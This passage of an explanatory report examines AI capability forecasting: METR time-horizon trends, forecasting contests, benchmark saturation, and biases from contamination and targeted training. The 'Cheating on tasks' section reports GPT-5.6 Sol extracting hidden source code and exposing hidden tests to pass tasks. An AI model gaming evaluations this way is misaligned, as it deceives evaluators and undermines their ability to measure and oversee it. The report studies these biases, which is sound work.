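Two METR estimates from around the date of the paper exceeded the simple logistic curve's reconstructed ceiling of 210 minutes. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, with a horizon of 289 minutes and an interval wide enough to include the ceiling. Ge and colleagues didn't include this model. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval that started at 5.3 hours, also above the ceiling.

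Version 1.1 of the benchmark generally lengthened recent systems' horizons, so a fair comparison should raise the ceiling too. Raising it by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon rose, gives about five and a half hours. The 40-hour horizons of November 2026 are more than seven times as long.

The model with two technologies held up for longer because it predicted no visible slowdown before July 2026. Extending the seven-month trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives a horizon of about six and a half hours in early July. By then, reasoning would have just passed its inflection point, with less than one doubling left. If base models were nearly flat, a rough calculation puts the plateau at about 13 hours at most, which is about a third of a working week.

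Ge and colleagues' model allows for new breakthroughs, so they could attribute almost any continued growth to one after the fact. To make the hypothesis testable, they would have to say in advance what counts as a new technology and what counts as an improvement in reasoning.

For part of 2026, the shortage of long tasks made it hard to see any slowdown, and cheating by models made it harder. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system that cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Compared with Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the first would suggest a plateau, the second a doubling time of under two months, and the third a doubling time of about a month.

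### Why the ceiling stays hidden

Early data can't show where horizons will stop, just as early test scores can't reveal a benchmark's ceiling. Long before the inflection, a logistic curve is almost exactly

$$H(t)\approx L\,e^{k(t-t_0)}$$

where $L$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ the inflection date and $k$ the growth rate. Doubling $L$ and moving $t_0$ later by $\ln 2/k$, which is one doubling time, leaves the formula unchanged. The data fix only a combination of the two. A ceiling of a month and a ceiling of a thousand years can fit the same early points.

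Small departures from the exponential also don't help much in detecting a ceiling. If time horizons followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 400 hours, a system at 40 hours would be only 10% below the exponential, a delay of about two weeks at the current pace. METR's intervals are far too wide to detect that. Even at its inflection point, the curve would be only a factor of two below the exponential. METR avoids logistic fits because small differences in the early data lead to wildly different ceilings.

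Another part of the AI 2027 model had the same problem. To estimate when AI would match the best human, the team fitted a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks. It put the best human at 1.5 and set the curve's ceiling at 2.0 by judgement, saying that values between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that AI was already close to it, which titotal didn't believe either. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached 1.5. The team defended its choice as an informed estimate based on METR's analysis and on scores people had achieved. That is reasonable, but fitting the curve doesn't test whether the assumed ceiling is right.

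Individual technologies can also level off while the overall trend continues. If each new training technique eventually quadruples the time horizon, following its own S-curve, and a new one arrives every eight months, the horizon doubles every four months on average. If new techniques arrived every 14 months instead, it would double every seven. In both cases, the horizon follows a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale, even though the gains from each technique level off.

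On this view, extending METR's line means predicting that researchers will keep finding new techniques at the same rate. Ge and colleagues accept that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, and leave it to people who know the technology to judge whether they will continue. If breakthroughs stopped, it would take a while to see this on the chart. In the example, the horizon would still grow almost fourfold after the last technique appeared, as much as it usually grows in about eight months.

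## Have benchmarks been solved sooner than forecasters expected?

Past scores rarely show which curve is right, but anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed. For language models, the record of such checks starts in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict scores on four benchmarks.

### Steinhardt's contest

The contestants were professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000, and they had to predict the best score on 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025. MMLU was one of the four tests, and another was MATH, a set of competition problems without multiple-choice options. The other two were about recognising actions in short videos (Something Something v2) and recognising images that somebody has altered to fool the system (adversarial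 CIFAR-10). Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Both language results were far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the contestants expected the odds of a correct answer to double within the year, but the odds rose about fourteenfold. The contestants had forecast a score of just over 50% for June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high, but a model reached that score three years earlier.

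The size of the MATH miss depended heavily on timing. Google published the result, from a system called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. Until then the record was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters still erred by giving almost no probability to a jump that then happened. But MMLU is better evidence than MATH of how much they generally underestimated progress, because DeepMind's Chinchilla had already reached about 68% on MMLU that spring.

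Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions, which may explain part of the MMLU miss. It can't explain the miss on MATH, because forecasters without that limit also underestimated progress there. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. Four years before that date, Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast. A reader of Steinhardt's review pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had collected such cases might have taken the possibility of a jump on MATH more seriously, although it's easy to find the right precedent afterwards.

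The next year's forecasts were better. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked his own predictions and those of several groups. Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023, which was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast in mid-2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt thought combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%.

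Steinhardt also looked at a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) predicted scores for 2024. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that scores on MATH would pass 55% by then, and they did so a year early. The AI experts did better, which surprised Steinhardt because the experts he had talked to informally had seemed even more pessimistic about progress than the forecasters. He suspected that people are more accurate when they write down numbers with a little money at stake, and that experts who choose to register forecasts are better at it than most.

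Steinhardt had published his reasoning in advance, so he could check that as well. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and could easily imagine them adding 14 points in total. The actual gain was about 18 points. He had forgotten that larger systems usually train on more data too.

### The forecasts for 2025

Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people predicted the best benchmark scores of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the survey's organisers. The median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right. The other four benchmarks were Cybench (professional cybersecurity competitions), OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer), FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems). The last two columns of the table convert the scores into growth in the odds of success.

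| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast growth in odds | Actual growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | × 3.0 | × 8.5 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | × 4.6 | × 8.2 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | × 2.1 | × 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | × 2.9 | × 1.7 |

Forecasters expected the odds of success to roughly triple on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but the odds rose more than that on one and less on the other. The four scores' total gain in log-odds was about a quarter larger than the median forecasts implied, so forecasters still underestimated progress, but by much less than in 2022.

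Of the respondents who shared their reasoning, many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores that might make their systems look dangerous. Others said the benchmark was hard but did not extrapolate its trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, and that companies were training their systems to do well on this test. Epoch AI's reviewer agreed with these arguments and was puzzled that the score stopped at 81%. Faulty questions probably affected only 5 to 10% of the test, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one system.

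According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, which made 40% much easier to predict.

The respondents were also unusually bullish, with half expecting that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Hypermind's contestants in 2021 were professional generalists, so the improvement since then may be partly due to the change in respondents. But in the 2025 survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as everyone else.

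Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 respondents. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The main exception was FrontierMath, where o3 jumped to 24% about a week after she registered her forecast. She also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting about $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. The median respondent made much the same mistake about revenue, even though the group expected fast progress.

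### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that METR's longest reported 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. She started from the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a few hours because recent growth looked faster.

By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed over 100 hours instead. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, so just one more doubling in the next ten months would bring the frontier to 24 hours. AI agents had also completed a few very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

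She also expected surprises because most month-long projects, unlike an hour of debugging, break into pieces that a team can usefully work on in parallel. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour pieces, they might complete far longer projects by dividing them up. She doubted this would fully work, because splitting up a project well is itself a long task. Still, she concluded in the Planned Obsolescence post that no solid trend ruled out the full automation of AI research that year, and she kept her estimate of its probability at 10%.

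METR's measurements from November 2026 put the frontier at about 40 hours. The January median was too low, and with a few weeks of the year left, the March guess looks too high. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 takes almost five months. (On the hardest tasks METR's measurements are uncertain enough that the true figure could be well above 40.)

A plain exponential could have done better than either forecast, depending on the starting year. The calculations below begin with the 4 hours 49 minutes that METR first reported for Claude Opus 4.5 and extend it to mid-November 2026, using the doubling times from the first version of METR's benchmark:

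| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Horizon in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 17 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 22 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 47 hours |

The shortest trend came closest, but forecasters could not have known in January that it would, and they had good reason to distrust two years of data.

Cotra's forecast of a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2026 was also too low. She had added about a year's growth, at the recent rate of 15.5 points a year, to the record at the time, 154. By late November the record was 173 or 174, and rescaling probably explains only part of the difference.

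### Benchmarks built to last

Some researchers have tried to write tests that would stay hard for years. Several of these tests lasted only months:

| Benchmark | Early result | Best result by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% at launch | 65%, with tools |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected version | 32% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% in the 2025 competition | 95% |
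| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% at launch | 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup |

Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in mid-2025, with research problems that can take a specialist days. That October, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that all existing systems together would solve less than 70% of the main benchmark, however many times they tried. To check, a researcher had GPT-5 try ten unsolved problems another 100 times each, and it solved none. By GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, AI systems had solved only 20 of 48 Tier 4 problems across all runs, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

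Six months later Tier 4 was saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6%, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the model had solved the last one by 12 September.

Some of the jump came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and dropped seven. Some of the problems that models had seemed unable to solve may have had wrong answers in the answer key. But GPT-5.2 scored only 32% on the corrected version, so the corrections don't explain most of the rise since December 2025.

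ARC-AGI tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples. In the 2025 contest on its second version, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Comparing that score with GPT-6 Astra's 95% exaggerates the progress, because the contest limited entrants' computing power. The third version makes a system explore small games without instructions. Every frontier system scored below 1% when this version came out in early 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

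The designers had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than a person, even in games it solved. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they reported that Astra had used fewer actions than the median human solver on 96% of levels. That result, like the 99.9% score, came from a setup that carries over the system's hidden reasoning from one action to the next. In the standard setup, which carries over only the notes the system chose to save, it scored 62.7%. A forecast for this benchmark has to specify the setup, because the two scores are 37 points apart.

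Progress has been slower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions from early 2025. The paper that introduced it said systems could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives the record in mid-February 2026 as 48.4%. By that figure, progress was a little slower than the paper had suggested was possible. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists higher scores of 53.1% in February, 58.7% in March and 64.7% in April, mostly for systems that could use tools such as web search.

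A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through the first and last of those three records, gives 58.5% for March, within 0.2 points of the actual score. Despite this close fit, the curve gives 86% for early September, when the best score in OpenAI's comparison was 65.0%, from Claude Fable 5.1. The record had barely moved in five months. GPT-6 Astra, which had just solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, scored 57.2%. The practical ceiling may be well below 100%, or developers may have put less effort into obscure academic knowledge.

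### Grading AI 2027

The clearest case of forecasters expecting too much is AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared each prediction with what had happened and found that, overall, reality was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario.

SWE-bench Verified was one of the larger misses. The scenario predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The result for time horizons depends on which predicted curve is used for comparison. Horizons grew at 104% of the pace of a central run of the timelines model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the group had published by mistake.

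The overall figure also depends on how the group averaged its results. It averaged within categories first so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. A plain average over all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. By mid-2026, the group had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90%. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after its publication would take 27 to 34 months.

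AI 2027 predicted some of the fastest progress of any detailed forecast published until then, faster than some of its own authors' median expectations. Progress at 70 to 90% of that pace would still have astonished most forecasters in 2021.

### Did trend lines do better than judgement?

Nobody has cleanly compared trend extrapolation with forecasters' judgment. In 2021 there was hardly any trend to extrapolate on MATH, since researchers had published results for only a couple of systems, all with low scores. Where there was a trend, ignoring it often made forecasts less accurate. Epoch AI thought this was one of the two main reasons the Cybench forecast was wrong, and Hypermind's 2022 forecast for MMLU was lower than what existing methods could probably already achieve.

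Trend lines worked best over about a year, on measures with a long history and no maximum score. Epoch AI's line for its index was only four or five months behind the record in November 2026. Trend lines did worse near the top of a percentage scale, where scores on SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam were both lower than a simple S-curve suggested. Steinhardt combined trends with a list of possible improvements and made good forecasts for both his benchmarks in 2023, although two results are too few to prove much.

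### Why forecasters were often too slow

New methods caused the largest misses. Minerva combined a large language model with extra training on mathematical text, and o3 was one of the new reasoning models. A trend line includes the average effect of past inventions, but forecasters can't use it to predict when a big one will arrive. They can allow for this by giving more probability to very high scores, but many didn't. Steinhardt noted that inexperienced forecasters tend to make their 95% intervals too narrow.

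Percentages also understate progress when scores are low. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other systems scored zero. If the odds of success tripled every six months, the score would rise from 3% to 8%, then 22%, then 46% after a year and a half. Extending the first gain in a straight line would give only 18% by then. It is therefore easy to overestimate how long a new benchmark will last, as when someone told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

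Caution probably contributed too. One participant in the early contests suspected that less informed forecasters predicted low scores because Hypermind showed them charts of current scores. Predicting a small change also feels safer than predicting a sevenfold increase, even when there is little evidence for either.

### Which benchmarks people remember

People discuss the MATH forecasts far more often than those for adversarial CIFAR-10, where progress was slower than the same forecasters expected. Benchmarks that stay hard without attracting much attention are rarely used as examples. Even among well-known benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found that only about half of those they checked were saturated.

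Benchmark designers add to the effect by choosing tasks that current systems fail. When scores start near zero, they can only surprise people by rising. Forecasting questions are also usually about the best score anyone achieves, so one unexpectedly strong system is enough to beat the forecast.

The contests of 2021 and 2025 avoid the problem of selective memory, because the organisers chose the benchmarks before anyone knew the results. Their first-year forecasts covered nine benchmarks. Scores rose clearly faster than expected on five, more slowly on two and about as expected on the other two. This is some evidence that forecasters underestimate progress, but the nine results aren't independent, because the same few AI systems often set several records. For example, GPT-6 Astra had the top scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, so a forecaster who was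 too low on all three may have made only one mistake.

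## How do contamination, targeted training and selection bias the trend?

Benchmark scores can overstate or understate ability, and how much this matters for a forecast depends on whether the error changes over time. A constant bias moves the trend line up or down without affecting its slope, but a bias that grows or shrinks also changes the slope, which causes larger errors the further ahead the trend is extrapolated.

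Suppose true time horizons double every six months for two years, which is four doublings, or 16-fold growth. If every measured horizon is twice the true one, measured growth is still 16-fold, so a forecaster gets the doubling time right but predicts each milestone six months too early. But if the first measurement is accurate and the inflation grows to twofold by the end, measured growth is 32-fold, or five doublings in 24 months, and the doubling time appears to be 4.8 months instead of six.

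Suppose the true horizon is 10 hours at the end of those two years and the measured one is 20. At the true rate, the true horizon will reach 160 hours in 24 months. A forecaster using measurements with the constant bias expects this in 18 months, and one using measurements with the growing bias expects it in about 14. The same inflation distorts the trend less if it builds up over a longer record. If it had taken six years to reach twofold, the measured doubling time would have been 5.5 months.

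### Contamination

Contamination means that a system's training data included benchmark tasks or their answers, so the system may recall a solution instead of working it out. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small language model was trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. The model averaged 53% on those benchmarks, compared with 42% after training on 15,000 clean examples. With 1.2 million clean examples it reached 61%, so a high score alone does not indicate contamination.

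Researchers can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. When they did this for GSM8K in 2024, some systems' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new set, according to *EsoLang-Bench* (2026). But Zhang, Jin and colleagues found no clear evidence that contamination had raised frontier systems' scores on a 2025 mathematics competition (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026).

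Some recent cases of contamination are extreme. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are language models without the later training that turns them into assistants, by letting each one keep writing after it had answered a benchmark question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test. It reproduced 96% of a programming benchmark this way, including the official solutions and a typo. Marking every leaked question wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85 to 69, moving it from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5 points. This adjustment is harsh, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway.

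SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination because its tasks come from public software projects. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 question three other systems about the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from just a task's ID. This proves exposure but doesn't show how much it raised scores. An earlier study cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) found that systems could name the correct file paths up to 76% of the time for the benchmark and up to 53% for files outside it, so some of what looks like memory may be good guessing.

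*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much contamination changed scores. It checked whether a system's training data probably included a software project, and whether the project's code still contained the fix a task asks for at the system's training cutoff. Removing tasks that met both conditions lowered success rates by 42.5% for 2023 and 5.2% for 2025. The clean scores were therefore about 57% of the reported ones in 2023 and 95% in 2025, so their growth factor over that period was about 1.65 times that of the reported scores. On this benchmark, contamination seems to have made progress look slower.

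Contamination can bias the trend even if the amount of it never changes. Suppose a system has always memorised 20% of the tasks, and its success rate on the rest rises from 20% to 80%. Its reported score rises from 36% to 84%. The share of that score due to memorisation falls from 44% to 5%, because a better system would have solved most of the memorised tasks anyway.

Wu and colleagues' clean tasks were also harder than average. The top submission scored 79% on all 500 tasks and 75% on the 174 clean ones. It would have scored about 78% on the clean tasks if they had the same mix of difficulty as the full set, so most of the drop comes from difficulty rather than memorization. On tasks that take people one to four hours, success rates fell by more than 20% for each of the top ten submissions, but at most 25 of those tasks were clean. If the larger drop is real, it complicates an argument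 in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that much of a contaminated benchmark's remaining value is in its hard, uncontaminated tasks, because someone would first have to identify which hard tasks are uncontaminated.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests the bias is growing. Schaeffer and Räuker found that the Chinese system Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept following the original rule. In a replication for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to know hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks and K3 on one. If this knowledge helped the newer system pass, its scores overstate its improvement over the older one. Neither ERNIE nor Kimi set the recent records on Epoch AI's index, so these cases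 alone wouldn't steepen that trend.

### Training for a particular test

A developer can also raise a score by training a system on close imitations of the test questions. Lo and Lo tested for this by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks, for example asking for lowercase filenames. In the replication for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84% to 68%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 76% to 63%.

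On a benchmark where the odds of success quadruple every year, a drop of that size would equal about eight months of progress for Kimi and five and a half for DeepSeek. Some of the changes may just have made the tasks harder. To find out whether targeted training steepens the trend, researchers would have to check whether the gap in performance between original and altered tasks is larger for newer systems than for older ones.

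Developers could still train systems for METR's tasks, even though most of the tasks are private. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading systems of 2025 were, and that their topics were public. A developer could train a system on those topics, perhaps without meaning to affect the chart. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), adds that developers can use reinforcement learning to train systems on any task a program can score. To avoid overestimating real ability, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than those developers train on, which is hard.

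Targeted training probably makes progress since 2024 look faster than it was, because developers have used it much more since then. But training on programming tasks also makes a system better at programming, so only part of the gain is inflation.

### Cheating on tasks

AI agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR reported increasingly clear examples in June 2025, and a year later they were frequent enough to ruin a measurement. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

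| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the first two estimates differ by more than nine months of progress, and the first and last by more than 16. The usual rule underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the runs overestimates the model if it mostly cheated on tasks it would otherwise have failed, and it also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

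METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. That is reasonable, but it means this result isn't an independent check on the trend. If cheating becomes more common, the usual rule will tend to hold measured horizons down, while cheating that reviewers miss will push them up.

### Choosing tasks that a program can score

METR mostly builds tasks that AI systems can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, and a program must be able to score the results. Both requirements can exclude kinds of work on which AI is improving slowly. When METR applied its method to computer tasks that depend on vision, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the vision tasks would be 19 to 24 months behind.

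METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, which suggests that the choice of tasks mainly affects the level. The slope would be too steep if training improved automatically scored work faster than other work. Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics makes this plausible. (Whether an honest success on such a task carries over to a real job is another matter.)

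### Human times from newcomers

METR's human times come from people who are new to a project. If newcomers were always slower than insiders by the same factor, this would affect only the level of the trend, but the factor may vary with task length. If a newcomer needs half an hour to find their way around the code, a task that takes an insider 30 minutes takes the newcomer an hour, and an eight-hour task takes eight and a half hours. The longer task is then four doublings above the shorter one in insider time but only about three in newcomer time, so progress would look too slow. On projects that take weeks to learn, the factor might instead grow with task length, which would make progress look too fast.

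Random errors in the human times can also bias the trend. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR will often have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times. This mostly inflates the horizons of the newest systems, since older ones failed those tasks anyway.

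*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a financial incentive to overstate the length of a task its author wrote for METR. Nobody completed the task under timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours a tester reported. The author and the tester both earned more if that number was higher. METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard version.

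The writer then repeated METR's analysis using only tasks with measured human times, and the forecast hardly changed. One likely reason is that AI systems in early 2025 failed most of the long tasks, so the exact lengths of those tasks made little difference. This was largely no longer true by 2026, when systems were solving tasks of eight hours or more.

### Which systems get reported, and when

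A record benchmark score is partly luck, so a growing number of submissions can raise the record without any improvement in the systems. If ten systems each have a true success rate of 80% and take a 500-task test, the best score will be about 83% on average. With a hundred such systems, it will be about 84.5%. These figures assume independent errors, so the real effect is probably smaller. Zhang and colleagues reduced the influence of outliers by estimating the 98th percentile of scores at each level of training compute instead of the maximum.

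Missing systems have the opposite effect. METR has limited capacity and warns against treating its chart as a complete record. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. If a missing system would have set a record, the measured frontier is too low until a measured system reaches the same level. Companies also choose which scores to publish and have more reason to publish the good ones.

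The shrinking release delays that titotal pointed out also steepen the trend. If a chart shows five doublings over 24 months of releases, but the delay before release fell from six months to two, developers finished the first and last systems 28 months apart. The doubling time was then 5.6 months, not 4.8. If developers started holding systems back for longer, the chart would understate progress.

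### Biases that hide progress

Faulty tasks make little difference while scores are low, but they flatten the trend near the top. OpenAI had software engineers check 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. Those flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so if no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

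Contamination can help a system get past such faults. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about six points. Its written reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't clearly ask for, and correctly identified it as part of a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a system scoring 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of those had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, which raises scores rather than lowering them.

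Poor prompting and unsuitable software around a model can also make it look less capable than it is. When METR ran the tasks from the first version of its benchmark on its old and new testing software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes on the old software to 78 on the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. A small inference budget, which limits how much text a system may generate and how many attempts it gets, also lowers scores. According to flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, the UK AI Security Institute found in June 2026 that larger budgets let frontier models solve harder tasks. If newer systems make better use of a large budget than older ones, testing them all with the same small budget will make progress look too slow.

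### How much the corrections change the trend

Developers can screen for memorised tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic flagged problems in three SWE-bench sets as showing signs of memorisation and left those problems out of its headline scores. Screening makes each score more trustworthy but harder to put on a trend line, because different systems' scores may cover different tasks.

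Private tasks offer more protection. The contributor who questioned METR's human times also recalculated the trend using only fully private tasks. This pushed back the forecast date for a month-long horizon by half a year when all systems were included, and by two years when only those since GPT-4o were. A METR researcher replied that the result was very noisy because it was based on so few tasks. Without METR's very short tasks, which are also private, the 80% interval for that date ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

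METR later tried several corrections on the larger version 1.1 of its benchmark:

| Correction | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Leave out public tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7.2; most others change by 5–10% |
| Adjust for errors in human times | Opus 4.6 falls by roughly 25–40%; little change for systems before Opus 4.5 |
| Cap human times at eight hours | Recent systems fall by 10–15% |
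| Fix a mistake in the curve fitting | Recent systems fall by up to 20%; older ones change less |

These corrections mostly lower the newest horizons, which makes the trend less steep. The lower horizon on private tasks may not be due to contamination, though. The difference came almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on them. METR suspects the model is simply good at that type of task.

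Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors in the human completion times lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to about 5.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, had a horizon of one hour. If the same adjustments left that figure unchanged, the doubling time between the two models would rise from 3.3 months to 5, still shorter than the seven months of METR's original trend.

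## Does a high benchmark score mean that an AI can do the real work?

A high benchmark score, even without contamination or cheating, shows only that a system can do the benchmark's tasks. When METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, the best system could do about half of the software tasks that take an expert an hour. Yet Kwa and colleagues noted that AI still couldn't reliably handle fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. Anyone forecasting when AI will do a job needs to know how large the gap is between benchmark performance and job performance, and whether it changes as scores rise.

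### How benchmark tasks differ from jobs

Suppose a company asks an analyst why customers are leaving. The analyst has to choose the data, ask colleagues what changed last spring, decide when the answer is good enough, and wait months to learn whether the advice worked. A benchmark designer testing the same skill would supply one clean file, ask for a particular number and write a program to check it. This tests data analysis fairly, but the designer has already done much of the analyst's job by choosing the data and deciding what counts as a correct answer.

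Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions and don't depend on knowledge that people pick up over years at one company. They also give quick feedback. If an AI agent's code crashes, the error appears within seconds and the agent can try again, but someone who picks a poor research direction may not find out for a year. And because a program scores the result, only what the program can check counts, so a report with the right number can pass even if it is too confusing to use.

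*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that designers often calibrate benchmarks to measure progress over older AI systems rather than to compare AI with people. A system can score highest on such a benchmark and still fall well short of an employee's standard.

### Code that passes the tests but fails the review

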